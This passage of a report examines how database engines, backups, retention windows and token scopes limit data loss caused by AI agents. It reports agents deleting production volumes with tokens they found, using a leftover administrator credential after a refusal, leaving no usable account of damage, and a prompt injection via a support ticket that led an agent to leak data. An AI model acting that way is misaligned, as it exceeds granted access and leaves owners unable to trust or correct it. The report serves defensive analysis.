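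These percentages are less precise than they look. Repeating a trial with the same model and wording nearly always gave the same result, so 432 trials amount to far fewer independent observations. When Kaya and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for MySQL's 15.3% was 7% to 25%. The rates also aren't estimates for everyday work, because most of the tasks contained a deliberate trap.

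The researchers also make LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool with a read-only mode for agents, and their team sells a related commercial product. They disclosed this in advance, released their records, and reported that four of their seven hypotheses had failed. But no human independently checked the program that scored the trials, and later reviews found several errors in its secondary measures, though none affected how it detected lost records.

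### Backups helped more consistently than restricted logins

The minimum backup had a much clearer effect than the choice of engine. Without preparation, 17 of the scripted mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 on MySQL, 18 on MariaDB and 15 on SQLite, but none did with the backup. This result partly confirms that the documented instructions work, since the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and nobody added legitimate data in between. A real restore could lose hours of orders. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore also left behind an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

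The least-privilege login worked well only where it blocked the command that agents misused. On Valkey and Kafka, it blocked commands that clear a whole database or delete a topic (a stream of messages), and the loss of original records fell to zero. It changed little on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where it still allowed agents to delete and update records because ordinary applications need to do both. In the disk-space task, agents that could not drop or empty a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Most of the damage the login prevented on PostgreSQL, MySQL and OpenSearch was deletion of the backup copy.

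After a refusal, agents also occasionally used an administrator's credential that the researchers had left in the database.

Command filters had similar gaps. The stronger filter stopped every scripted mass update that the restricted login allowed, but the researchers had written the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Neither measure stopped a staging clean-up from running against production, because the login permitted each statement and the filter classed each one as normal. Only the backup saved the data in that case. The agent at PocketOS made much the same error when it assumed that a volume belonged only to staging.

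Kaya and colleagues tested database engines as their makers distribute them, not rented database services, so their results don't apply directly to providers. A service such as Amazon RDS makes automated backups unless the customer turns them off, so its customers start closer to the condition in which the scripted mistakes caused no permanent loss. An agent connected only to the database can't delete those backups with a SQL statement, whereas it could delete the copy of the orders table used in the experiment. Providers can therefore turn on backups, the measure that helped most, for every customer and keep such an agent from deleting them. Backups protect less against an agent that also has a token for the management API, as Grigorev discovered when his automated snapshots disappeared with the database.

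Live agents never faced a system with prepared backups, so the experiment also can't show whether they would have tried to delete those too.

### Whether the engine matters more than the model

Kaya and colleagues also tried to compare the engine's influence with the model's. They counted the trials in which an agent issued a destructive statement, whether or not it worked. The share of such trials ranged from 35.9% on Valkey to 62.0% on SQLite, a spread of 26.2 percentage points. Across the four models, it ranged from 50.0% to 56.4%, a spread of 6.4 points. The first spread is 4.1 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.65 to 14.9. Because the whole interval lies above 1, the result met the rule they had registered for concluding that the share varied more across engines than across models.

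They then showed why this ratio proves little. The highest and lowest of nine numbers tend to lie further apart than the highest and lowest of four, even by chance alone. In simulations where engines and models mattered equally, the typical ratio was about 1.5, and 3% to 10% of runs had a ratio of at least 4.1.

The count also wrongly included deletions and updates that the task had asked for, and it missed the forms of update that agents use on Valkey and OpenSearch, which made those engines look safer. After the researchers added the missing updates and limited the analysis to tasks with hazards, the ratio fell to 1.9, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.2. That interval includes 1, so the data no longer show that engines varied more than models.

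The models also had trouble using some engines, completing only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey. An agent that can't write a valid command will issue fewer destructive ones. On the five engines that every model could operate, the ratio was 0.44, which would mean that models varied more than engines, but this interval also includes 1.

Permanent loss is a better measure of the effect of defaults than attempts are, because an automatic snapshot does not affect whether an agent tries to drop a table, only what happens afterwards. Permanent loss ranges from 0% to 15.5% across engines and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. These spreads are almost equal. The ratio of the engine spread to the model spread is 1.13, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.39. This fits the claim that defaults partly decide the damage, but does not support the stronger claim that they matter more than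 the model.

Even this comparison covers only the defaults that engines have now, not what defaults could achieve. Seven of the nine engines had no usable undo by default. If all nine had kept a copy before destroying anything, the spread between engines might have been smaller and the total loss much lower. A narrow spread can therefore mean either that defaults have no effect or that most engines lack the same useful default.

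Changing the agent's environment is more informative. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary state until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less often. The researchers designed both the system and the tests, and changes to local files are easier to hold back than changes to a busy live database. Still, the result suggests that a delay before changes become final can limit damage without making agents less useful.

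### Would better models make defaults irrelevant?

One objection to safer defaults is that they will have little left to prevent if models stop making destructive mistakes. The experiment gives this objection some support. Gemma-4-12B permanently destroyed protected records most often, at more than five times the rate of Granite-4.1-8B, which did so least often. All the models were small enough to run on one laptop, so customers who use frontier models may see far fewer mistakes on the same tasks.

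But more capable models were not more careful in these trials. Gemma was among the best of the four at ordinary database work, and Granite was often among the worst. On OpenSearch, the two models that could use the engine well lost protected records in 27% of the hazardous trials, compared with 6% for the two that could not. Size also made little difference. A model with 4 billion parameters caused permanent loss in 12.0% of trials and one with 35 billion in 12.7%, though each had only one run per task. In SABER, harmful-action rates also changed little between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. These results don't rule out progress through training aimed specifically at caution, which may have little to do with size.

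Wang and colleagues reply that some of the facts that make an action safe are missing from the request, which would be a problem even for a perfect model. In the case Salomon and colleagues describe, dropping the table was right because the developer had just made it and planned to rebuild it. The same command against a neighbouring table could have been a disaster. A more capable model can't know which tables matter if nobody has told it and nothing in the database indicates it.

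This reply is right about some mistakes but not all. A better model could look for clues, such as whether an application still reads the table, or ask the user. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask questions improved their success by up to 74%. But questions take up the user's time, and the developers in Salomon's case had turned off approvals to avoid interruptions. Better models may ask fewer and better questions. The missing information therefore limits how far mistakes can fall, but it doesn't show that they will stay common.

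The number of mistakes also depends on how much work agents do. If the error rate falls to a tenth while agents carry out ten times as many operations, the number of mistakes stays the same. People may also give a model wider access as they come to trust it, so each mistake can destroy more.

A provider also can't choose which model its customers use. The same API receives commands from the best available model and from one that runs on a laptop, and the provider usually can't tell which is which. Better models would still weaken the case for an expensive default, because it would prevent fewer losses for the same cost. They would weaken the case less for a cheap default, such as taking a snapshot before a table is deleted.

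## Deletion and retention: what can be undone, and for how long

### Deleting a database and emptying it

Whether a company can undo an agent's mistake depends first on which channel the agent used. A safeguard against deleting a server or volume through the management API often doesn't stop an agent from emptying the tables over a database connection, because the provider never receives a deletion request.

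On 29 April 2026, the same week that Railway extended its protection for deleted volumes, one of its customers lost data that this protection could not restore. *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB* (jersonch1, 2026) describes how the customer was setting up a demo version of an application for a salon business in Peru and copied the production database's address by mistake. The customer then ran a Prisma command that empties a database and rebuilds its structure, with a flag that skips the confirmation, and two more commands wrote demo data over the result. The salon's customer records and appointments were lost, and Railway's protection did not apply because nobody had deleted the volume itself. The customer had scheduled no backups, and Railway replied that it had no way to recover the data. Tax receipts and images survived because the tax authority and an image-hosting company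 held them.

The thread mentions no agent, but Railway would have handled an agent's command the same way. *Volume data loss*, another thread on Railway's forum, describes a healthy volume that held about 1 GB, although the tables were empty. That customer had also never set up backups.

| Safeguard | If an agent deletes the server or volume | If an agent drops tables or changes rows |
|---|---|---|
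| Deletion protection | Blocks the deletion until someone turns the setting off | No effect |
| Soft delete | Allows a restore until the set period ends | No effect |
| Snapshots and change history tied to the resource | Often disappear with it | Allow a restore within the retention window |
| A separate copy | Allows a restore to the time of the copy | Allows a restore to the time of the copy |

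### How a delayed deletion works

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the procedure behind the dashboard's 48-hour window. A customer who removes a volume first stages the change and then deploys it. Railway's server checks that the customer has access to the environment, is an administrator and has completed two-factor login, if the account uses it. The server then starts a background process:

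1. The process writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record. The data stays on the disk.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. If nobody cancels, it detaches the volume from its services, has the host machine destroy the data, and updates Railway's records.

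If an error interrupts the process, the system clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so an error before the last step leaves the volume in place.

When an agent deletes something, an email alerting the owner may matter almost as much as the deletion delay, because the owner may not be watching. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer who had deleted a production volume a few minutes earlier asked whether Railway had a copy. The reply pointed to a restoration link that Railway had emailed when the volume was deleted. But if agents create and delete volumes all day, the owner may miss the one important email among dozens of routine ones.

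In the published code, the delay applied only if the calling program set a flag for it and supplied the user and an identifier for the change. If any of these was missing, the function deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly. It would have been safer to delay every deletion unless the caller explicitly requested otherwise.

### Railway's API change

The API's `volumeDelete` call had no delay, and this had caused a loss before the PocketOS incident. On 13 April 2026, eleven days earlier, a customer was trying to fix a database that would not start because two volumes were mounted in the same place. The customer deleted one with `volumeDelete`, then discovered that it held the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, as the API documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window covered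 only dashboard deletions. Railway's staff therefore knew about the difference, but the company changed it only after the PocketOS incident.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced around 1 May 2026 that volumes deleted through the API can now also be restored for 48 hours. It cites agents as the reason: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a command-line tool for sending web requests).

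Railway customers can't shorten the 48-hour delay between deleting a volume and the destruction of its data, so the delay works as a rule rather than a default. This makes it harder for an agent to defeat than deletion protection on Amazon RDS, which an agent can switch off if its token allows changes to the database. An agent could still empty the tables on a Railway volume over a database connection.

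Deletion protection prevents the outage as well as the loss. Soft delete takes a resource out of service immediately, and the application stays down until somebody restores the resource.

### What other providers keep after a deletion

Some providers keep the whole deleted resource. Neon's *Project recovery, 100 Free plan projects, and MCP quick setup* announced in December 2025 that customers could recover a project within seven days of deleting it. A Neon project contains a customer's databases, their branches and related settings. Connection strings, which contain the addresses and passwords that applications use to connect, work again after a recovery, according to Neon's *Manage projects*. Customers have to reconfigure some integrations, such as monitoring, and create new credentials for file storage.

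Neon makes an exception for projects that handle American health data under the HIPAA privacy law. Deleting one is immediate and permanent, so customers with some of the most sensitive records cannot undo it.

Neon's MCP server includes a tool for recovering projects, so an agent that notices it has deleted one by mistake can restore it without waiting for a person. Neon's *Recover a deleted branch* describes a similar seven-day window for single branches, but the feature is in preview and not all customers have it.

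Neo4j Aura, a hosted graph database, has a longer window of 30 days in which customers can restore a deleted project, although analytics sessions end permanently, according to Neo4j's *Delete and restore projects*. A project administrator can delete a project, but only an owner or administrator of the whole organisation can restore it. An agent with a project administrator's rights could therefore delete a project that neither it nor that administrator could restore.

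Google Cloud also allows 30 days to restore a deleted project, which can contain many services. But Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that some of them, such as its file storage service, may delete their data sooner.

Other providers destroy the resource but keep a copy. ScyllaDB used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can choose any period up to 60 days. They can also set the period to zero in the delete request, so an agent could delete the cluster and its backups in one call. Because the backups are nightly, a customer who restores one can still lose up to a day of changes.

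According to Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service*, Snowflake automatically takes a snapshot before a storage volume attached to an application is deleted, and keeps the snapshot for seven days unless the customer opts out. This default covers disks used by Snowflake's service for running applications, not database tables, so it would not help if an agent dropped a table.

Supabase keeps nothing for the customer. According to Supabase's *Database Backups*, deleting a project permanently removes all its data, including the backups.

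Amazon RDS has both safe and unsafe defaults. AWS's *CreateDBInstance* shows that deletion protection is off by default for databases created through the API. When a caller deletes a database, RDS immediately removes its automated backups by default, according to *DeleteDBInstance*. But RDS also takes a final snapshot by default, which does not expire.

To delete an RDS database, the caller must either name a final snapshot or explicitly skip it. AWS's own sample request skips it and leaves the setting for automated backups at its default, which deletes them. A script or agent that copied this example would delete the database and its automated backups in a single call, with no final snapshot. RDS also does not take a final snapshot of a database in a failed state, so the caller has to skip it to delete the database. An agent might well face this situation while trying to repair a fault.

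A caller can ask RDS to retain the automated backups, but AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that they still expire on the schedule in place when the database was deleted. With the API's default retention of one day, the last of them would soon be gone. As a last resort, AWS advises customers to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Support did recover the DataTalks.Club database.

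### Backups that disappear with their source

In a cascading deletion, deleting one resource automatically deletes others that belong to it. This prevents forgotten copies from accumulating and adding to the bill. But if the same command deletes a database and its backups, the backups offer no protection against that command, though they may still be useful after a bad update or a dropped table.

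Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning Crane quoted, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway makes these backups as copy-on-write snapshots, which helps explain why they are deleted too. The snapshots store only data that differs from the volume and other snapshots, and share the rest, so they are small and quick to create but are not complete, separate copies. Railway's deletion process ends with a recursive destroy in ZFS, a file system in which that command also removes a volume's snapshots. This supports but doesn't prove Crane's claim that PocketOS's ordinary backups were stored with the volume.

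Railway's new delay on deleting backups gives customers two days to act, after which the backups disappear too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends that customers also export their data regularly and store it elsewhere, because only such an export survives the deletion of the volume or project. But its instructions tell customers to create the storage bucket for these exports in the same project. If deleting the project also deletes its buckets, the exports would be lost as well. Storage outside Railway, which the guide mentions as an alternative, would be safer.

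A backup's location matters, but so does whether an agent holds the credentials for it. The export job in Railway's guide needs a key that can write to the bucket, and an agent that can read the job's settings can read the key. RDS partly addresses this by keeping any automated backups that a customer has replicated to another AWS region, even when the caller chooses not to retain backups.

Provider-held backups are out of an agent's reach, but customers can't rely on them. Abdelwahab described offsite disaster backups, but Railway told jersonch1 in an automated reply that it kept no hidden snapshots or other copies at the infrastructure level. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a Railway employee had likewise told a customer that the company did not maintain automatic backups of volumes.

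These statements are hard to reconcile. Railway may keep disaster backups only for its own failures and not count them when customers ask for help, or some of the replies may have been wrong. antjanlaban made the same API call that destroyed PocketOS's volume and was told the data was gone, but Railway recovered PocketOS's data. Nobody has explained the difference, and the two volumes may not have had the same backup copies.

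### Restoring data to an earlier moment

Point-in-time recovery is the most precise remedy after an agent has dropped a table or changed thousands of rows. PostgreSQL records each change in a write-ahead log before it updates the stored tables, and the provider saves this log along with occasional full copies of the database. If the mistake was made at 14:05, the customer might choose to restore the database to its state at 14:04. The provider then loads the latest full copy made before 14:04 and replays the log up to that minute.

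A daily backup is less precise. If it runs at midnight, a customer who restores it after the same mistake loses 14 hours of legitimate work. Supabase estimates that its point-in-time recovery loses at most two minutes of changes, because it normally saves the log every two minutes.

Providers restore data in different ways. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes creating a new database next to the damaged one. The customer then has to copy the missing rows back or switch the application to the new database, but this preserves any orders that arrived after the mistake. Replit replaces the live data instead. The customer can then restore to an earlier time but not a later one, so choosing the wrong time can destroy good data. Before restoring, Replit customers can inspect the database's history without changing anything. Supabase makes the project inaccessible during a restore, which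 takes longer for larger databases.

The history can also have gaps. If Railway's storage for the PostgreSQL log is unreachable for long enough, the database discards part of the log to avoid running out of disk space, and the customer can restore only from a shorter period. For MySQL, Railway keeps the log on the database's own disk until the upload succeeds, which avoids gaps but can fill the disk.

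Point-in-time recovery is off by default on Railway. A customer who turns it on today can't restore yesterday's data, because the log needed to restore it wasn't saved. Unlike the 48-hour delay on deletions, the feature can't help customers who first learn about it after an accident.

### How long the history lasts

In August 2023, Neon kept seven days of history by default for every database, including those on the free plan. The default is now six hours on the free plan and one day on paid plans, according to Neon's *History window* (updated November 2026). Only paying customers can extend it. Neon still recommends seven days for production databases, because people may not notice an error for several days.

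The default history is probably short because of cost, since a longer history takes up more storage. Replit's *March 14, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, includes a setting for the length of history on its Neon databases, added in response to feedback about cost. Replit nevertheless turns on seven days of point-in-time recovery for new production databases, which also run on Neon, so the short default is a business decision rather than a technical limit.

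How far back Supabase customers can restore their data depends on their plan. The current documentation describes daily backups for all projects, including free ones, but gives a restore window only for paid plans and advises free customers to export their data. An older version of the page listed daily backups only for paid projects. Two smaller services, Prisma and Netlify, also set limits by plan. Prisma takes daily snapshots of its hosted PostgreSQL databases but skips days without activity. Netlify makes backups on a schedule and each time a customer publishes a site.

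| Service and plan | Default for restoring changed data | Longest window available |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, all plans, August 2023 | 7 days | 7 days free, 30 days Pro |
| Neon Free | 6 hours, up to 1 GB of history | 6 hours |
| Neon Launch | 1 day | 7 days |
| Neon Scale | 1 day | 30 days |
| Replit, production databases | 7 days | 7 days, or 28 on higher plans |
| Supabase Free | No stated window | Customer's own exports |
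| Supabase Pro | Daily backups for 7 days | 28 days with a paid add-on |
| Supabase Team | Daily backups for 14 days | 28 days with a paid add-on |
| Supabase Enterprise | Daily backups for up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Amazon RDS, created through the API | 1 day | 35 days |
| Amazon RDS, created in the console | 7 days | 35 days |
| Railway PostgreSQL | None | About 4 weeks of point-in-time recovery |
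| Railway MySQL | None | 7 days of point-in-time recovery |
| Prisma Postgres | Daily snapshots for 7 days, or 30 on Business | Set by the plan |
| Netlify Database | Scheduled backups for 3 days on Free, 7 on Personal, 30 on Pro and Enterprise | Set by the plan |

Railway's scheduled backups, which are also off by default, can restore older data than its point-in-time recovery can. Railway keeps monthly backups for 89 days, but a customer who restores one may lose several weeks of changes.

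An agent with enough access can shorten some of these windows. One request to Neon's management API can set a project's history window to zero, which turns off point-in-time recovery for all its branches. Neon automatically removes records that fall outside the new window. An agent asked to reduce the database bill might do this to save money, and nobody would notice a problem until somebody needed the history.

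### The timing rule

Deleted data can be restored only if the retention window is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake and act on it. If a deletion happens on Friday at 17:00 and somebody notices on Monday at 9:00, 64 hours have passed. A 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday at 17:00.

If the agent had emptied the tables that Friday instead of deleting the volume, the last good state would have become unrecoverable on Neon's free plan at 23:00 that evening. On Neon's paid plans and on RDS databases created through the API, the default window would have run out at 17:00 on Saturday. Replit's seven days would have been enough. But if the only person who understood the database had also been away the following week, the mistake would have been 232 hours old, or nearly ten days, and Replit's window would have expired too.

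With daily backups, a customer may have less than the full retention period to recover from a mistake. The last good copy may be almost a day old when the mistake happens, and its retention period starts when the copy is made. If a provider keeps each backup for seven days, the customer may have only slightly more than six days to notice the mistake and act.

Customers miss these deadlines. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026), the owner of a live client's project asked for help after the 48 hours had passed, and a Railway employee answered that the project was beyond recovery. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho, who had taken a few months off from small projects, wrote a day after Railway's deletion date for two volumes and was told that the date was "a hard cutoff". A customer on Supabase's site had seven days of backups but needed one from nine days earlier,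 and asked whether moving to a plan with a longer window would bring it back. Another user doubted it would. Replit states in its documentation that increasing the window does not recreate expired history.

How long people take to notice a mistake depends on what happened. When an agent deletes the main production database, the application stops working and customers complain, often within minutes. Grigorev and Crane both learned of their losses quickly, and 48 hours would have been enough for either. A wrong update to a few hundred prices, or the deletion of old invoices, may go unnoticed until the end of the month.

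Retention windows should therefore be longer for changes to data than for deletions of whole resources, but the defaults are often the other way round. Neon allows seven days to recover a deleted project, but only six hours or one day to reverse a change inside it. Railway gives every customer 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, but no way to recover a dropped table unless they have set up backups. There are technical reasons for this, since a provider can keep a deleted volume by waiting to erase it, but has to store the log continuously to reverse changes. But these defaults give the least protection against the mistakes that take longest to discover. Neglected resources are an exception, as willykleitinho's volumes show.

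People could take longer to notice a deletion when an agent made it. Agents can work overnight or over a weekend, and a person who did not type the command may not know that anything happened. The agent's report may not help, since some agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment left no usable account of the damage.

Responding to a deletion also takes time. The person who finds the problem may not have permission to fix it, as with Neo4j's projects, and Netlify allows only a team owner to restore a backup. On Google Cloud, the owner of a restored project has to reconnect it to a billing account, and may have to wait a few hours before doing so. A company can check whether its retention window is long enough by timing a practice restore, as Railway's guide recommends, adding the longest period for which nobody checks the system, and comparing the total with the window.

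### Drawbacks of delayed deletion

Keeping a deleted volume for a grace period can also block new deployments. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer on Railway's free plan wanted to reinstall a service they had deleted. Railway refused the new deployment because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit. The customer asked how to force the deletion and was told that customers could not do this themselves during the 48-hour grace period.

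Automated tests can run into this problem more often. Many teams create a fresh volume for each test and delete it afterwards. With one test an hour, a 48-hour delay would leave 48 deleted volumes in storage at any time, or 240 GB of unwanted data if each held 5 GB. Developers who wrote deployment scripts for Railway's old API could reasonably assume that a volume was gone once the delete call succeeded, and some of those scripts may now fail when they reach a limit.

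RDS similarly allows at most 40 retained automated backups per account in each region, and a delete request that would exceed the limit returns an error. The easiest way to fix a script that fails this way is to change its delete command so that it doesn't retain backups. A developer or agent may then copy that command into a production script, where the backups matter.

A delay could also mislead an agent that has to free up space. If it deletes a volume and the account is still over its limit, the agent may conclude that it has to delete more. Providers could reduce this risk by stating in the API's response that the volume will still take up space for 48 hours. They could also exclude deleted resources from the limit, at their own expense.

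Some customers need immediate deletion, for example because they have a legal duty to erase personal data or because a disk contains a leaked password. Providers could offer them a separate command for permanent deletion that ordinary tokens can't use. Test volumes could have a shorter delay if the customer labels them as disposable when creating them, before an agent has any reason to delete them. Both arrangements would keep the delay as the default for customers who don't choose otherwise.

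## Token scope: how much one credential can do

Requiring a special token for permanent deletion would protect customers only if their agents normally held tokens without that permission. The agent at PocketOS had found a token of the most powerful kind Railway issues.

### Four limits on a token

A token's scope can limit which resources it reaches, which actions it allows, which environment it works in (such as production or staging) and how long it lasts. Crane needed a token to manage web domains at PocketOS. A token scoped to that task would have allowed changes only to one project's domains in one environment, and would have expired when the work was done. The token he got was long-lived and had no limit on resources, actions or environments.

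Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to work by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It explains that companies settled for a looser approach, giving each role a fixed set of permissions, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task.

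Fixed permission sets tend to be far too large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. This excess persists because most holders never use it, but agents may be more likely to do so. In tests covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an overpowered tool in more than 30% of cases, although a weaker one would have worked.

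The API checks what a token allows, not why the customer created it, so a token made for one job can be used for another. Someone who made a token to manage web domains may remember its purpose, but an agent that finds it in a file sees only a string of characters and can discover what it allows by trying it.

Some tokens gain access to more projects after they are created. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, a full-access token also covers any project the customer later creates or joins, so a year-old token can reach a database made today.

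### Railway's four levels

Railway customers can create three kinds of token by hand. The fourth kind of credential comes from OAuth, a standard way for a user to approve an app's access in the browser. A workspace is the shared area where a team keeps its projects.

| Railway credential | Where it works | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | All the customer's workspaces and projects | Anything the customer can do |
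| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | As much as a workspace administrator |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No separate limit on actions in the documentation |
| OAuth access | Workspaces or projects that the user picks | As much as the approved role: viewer, member or administrator |

Railway's *Public API* says that a customer gets an account token by selecting "No workspace" in a list. This option sounds restrictive but grants the widest access available. After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab acknowledged that the steps for creating a token had not made the right choice obvious, and promised that Railway would revisit the design. The documentation still described the same option in December 2026.

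Railway had noticed the problem three months before the incident. When it launched OAuth for outside apps in January, Railway (2026) wrote that until then customers had made tokens by hand and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

Narrow tokens can also fail in ways that push people towards wider ones. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao could not get a workspace token to work and had not realised that workspace tokens were a separate kind. A reply explained that the resources jjao was trying to access required an account token.

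Some larger Railway customers restrict which projects each employee can open, but Railway's *Access groups* warns that a workspace token can still reach every project, because it belongs to the workspace and not to a person. An agent that found such a token on an employee's computer could delete things in projects the employee can't see.

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A project token limited to staging should have failed against anything in production. But if Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service, he would have needed a production token, and every token Railway documents that can change domains can also delete a volume. The three kinds of token that users create by hand differ only in where they work, while OAuth also limits actions, through the roles described in Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*. This partly settles Crane's dispute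 with Railway over whether every token had full powers. Only an administrator can delete a volume from the dashboard, so Railway would probably have refused the deletion if an app with member access had requested it.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has made it quicker to create a token with narrow permissions. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions such as "Read-Only" and "Full Access". Instructions can link to a form with the right set already selected, so a customer who follows the instructions gets a narrow token without having to understand the alternatives.

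### Supabase's MCP server

Customers configure Supabase's MCP server through the web address they give to their agent's software. Adding `read_only=true` to the address makes every query run as a database user that can't change anything. Adding `project_ref` and a project's identifier limits the agent to that project.

In July 2026, Supabase described both settings in its public code repository as "Recommended by default", but neither was on by default. The basic address on the same page included neither setting, so it gave an agent write access to every project in the organisation the customer chose at login. Supabase said that addresses copied from its dashboard or documentation would have the settings filled in.

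*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quoted Supabase's documentation in July 2025 as offering a configuration that "uses read-only, project-scoped mode by default". By November, the documentation's example was less cautious. Its ready-made address listed groups of tools but included neither safety setting, and Supabase warned in a note that all projects would be accessible if the customer selected none.

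Supabase has also loosened its advice on production data. In May 2026 it told customers not to connect the server to production. By November it accepted such a connection if the task required production data, preferably with access that was read-only and limited to one project.

Supabase has added a confirmation form for destructive SQL statements, but if the customer's agent software can't display the form, the statement runs without this extra step. When the software can't display a form for deleting a notebook, which is a saved collection of queries, the server blocks the deletion. Customers with older software therefore get more protection for saved queries than for production tables. Customers can also turn off the confirmations in the server address, and some agent software answers the forms automatically.

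The criticism Willison discussed concerned an attack rather than a mistake, but the same settings limit both. The security company General Analysis had shown that instructions hidden in a support ticket could lead a developer's agent to copy private data into the ticket. The database restricted who could read which rows, but the agent connected with a role exempt from those restrictions.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains the company's reasoning. Its author first wanted to dispute the test set-up, then concluded that people who build software by prompting an AI do work directly on production databases, with no security team to stop them. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, so Supabase decided that customers should never connect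 agents to production data. It also promised tokens with narrower permissions and a "production mode" that would restrict risky behaviour when a project held real customer data.

This diagnosis is a good argument against relying on recommendations. If customers work on production because nobody stops them, many will also paste the basic address without reading the advice around it. Supabase has a reason to allow writing, because it built the server to help developers create applications, and an agent in read-only mode can't add a table or create a branch. It has less reason to open every project, since an agent confined to one project can still build in it and loses mainly the tools for listing, creating and pausing projects. Supabase could require each customer to name a project or state that the agent needs them all.

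Supabase has made more progress on who authorises an agent. According to Supabase (2026), only an organisation's owner could previously authorise a connection between Claude and Supabase. Since August, customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who manage logins through Okta, an identity service, can give each employee's agent that employee's role. A developer's agent is then limited to the developer's permissions, but it still gets all of them.

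Supabase has also narrowed its access tokens, 11 months after promising to do so. Before 10 August 2026, a token could do anything the customer's account could, in every organisation and project (Supabase, 2026). By December, new tokens from the dashboard had limited permissions by default. Older tokens still have full access, and so do tokens that customers create by logging in to the command-line tool through the browser. Agents often use the command line, so the new default doesn't cover many of them.

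Some of the new permissions still bundle harmless actions with destructive ones. According to Supabase, the permission that lets a token pause or restart a project also lets it delete the project, which destroys the backups as well. The MCP server has no tool for deleting projects, but an agent that could read the server's token in a configuration file could send the deletion request directly to the management API.

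### How long a token lasts

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten token stays dangerous. Most providers leave the date to the customer. An anonymous Railway customer asked for expiry dates about four years ago in *Add expiration for tokens*. Railway marked the request as planned, but its current documentation still describes no expiry for tokens that customers create manually. Supabase has let customers set an expiry date since its *Dashboard Updates* (2025).

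Sanity's *Set API token expiration in Manage* (2026) announced a similar option for Sanity, a service that stores website content. The default is still "no expiration". Once a customer has set a date, they can change it, even to a later one, but can't remove it.

GitHub, which hosts software code, has stronger defaults. It deletes tokens that nobody has used for a year, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Its newer "fine-grained" tokens can be limited by repository and permission, whereas a "classic" token reaches every repository the user can access. By default, organisations accept only fine-grained tokens with lifetimes of 366 days or less. In October 2024, however, GitHub (2024) began to allow fine-grained tokens with no expiry for personal projects, because developers said they needed this to give up classic tokens.

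Browser login avoids much of this problem. When a customer connects an agent to Railway's MCP server, a browser opens and the customer logs in and chooses which workspaces or projects to share. The agent's software then receives a token that expires after one hour, and no permanent token is stored in a configuration file.

An app can keep its access long after an access token expires by requesting a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. If the user revokes the app's access, the refresh token stops working at once, but an access token already issued may work for up to another hour. Railway may also skip the approval screen for an app the user has approved before, so the user may not get a chance to reconsider which projects to share.

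In its instructions for agents, Railway advises choosing "the narrowest token that does the job", but it recommends the command-line tool to agents working on the user's own machine. Logging in to that tool saves a session on the machine, where another agent might later find it.

Short token lifetimes protect customers when an agent comes across an old token, but they don't prevent mistakes made with a current one. An hour-long lifetime leaves more than enough time for an accident, since the agent at PocketOS caused one in nine seconds.

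Database passwords need separate limits, because even a narrow Supabase token does not restrict an agent that connects with one. Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes an alternative, off by default, that gives a team member access to particular database roles for anything from a few minutes to 90 days. The customer can limit this access to branches.

### Telling an agent's calls from a person's

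Agents that use AWS's managed MCP servers act with the customer's own credentials and permissions, but AWS marks their requests. According to a post on AWS's security blog, a customer can write a rule that refuses all marked requests or only those for certain actions. For example, a company could let its engineers delete databases but prevent their agents from doing so through these servers.

AWS automatically marks only the requests that pass through its own MCP servers. Customers who run their own MCP servers have to change the server's code to label its requests, as AWS explains in another post. An agent that runs an AWS command or Terraform directly bypasses AWS's servers, so a rule based on the mark would not have stopped the agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club database.

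AWS used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, and some customers denied them to block agents. AWS now warns in its troubleshooting guide that those permissions no longer have any effect, even in rules that deny access. A customer who missed the change could have lost this protection without altering a setting.

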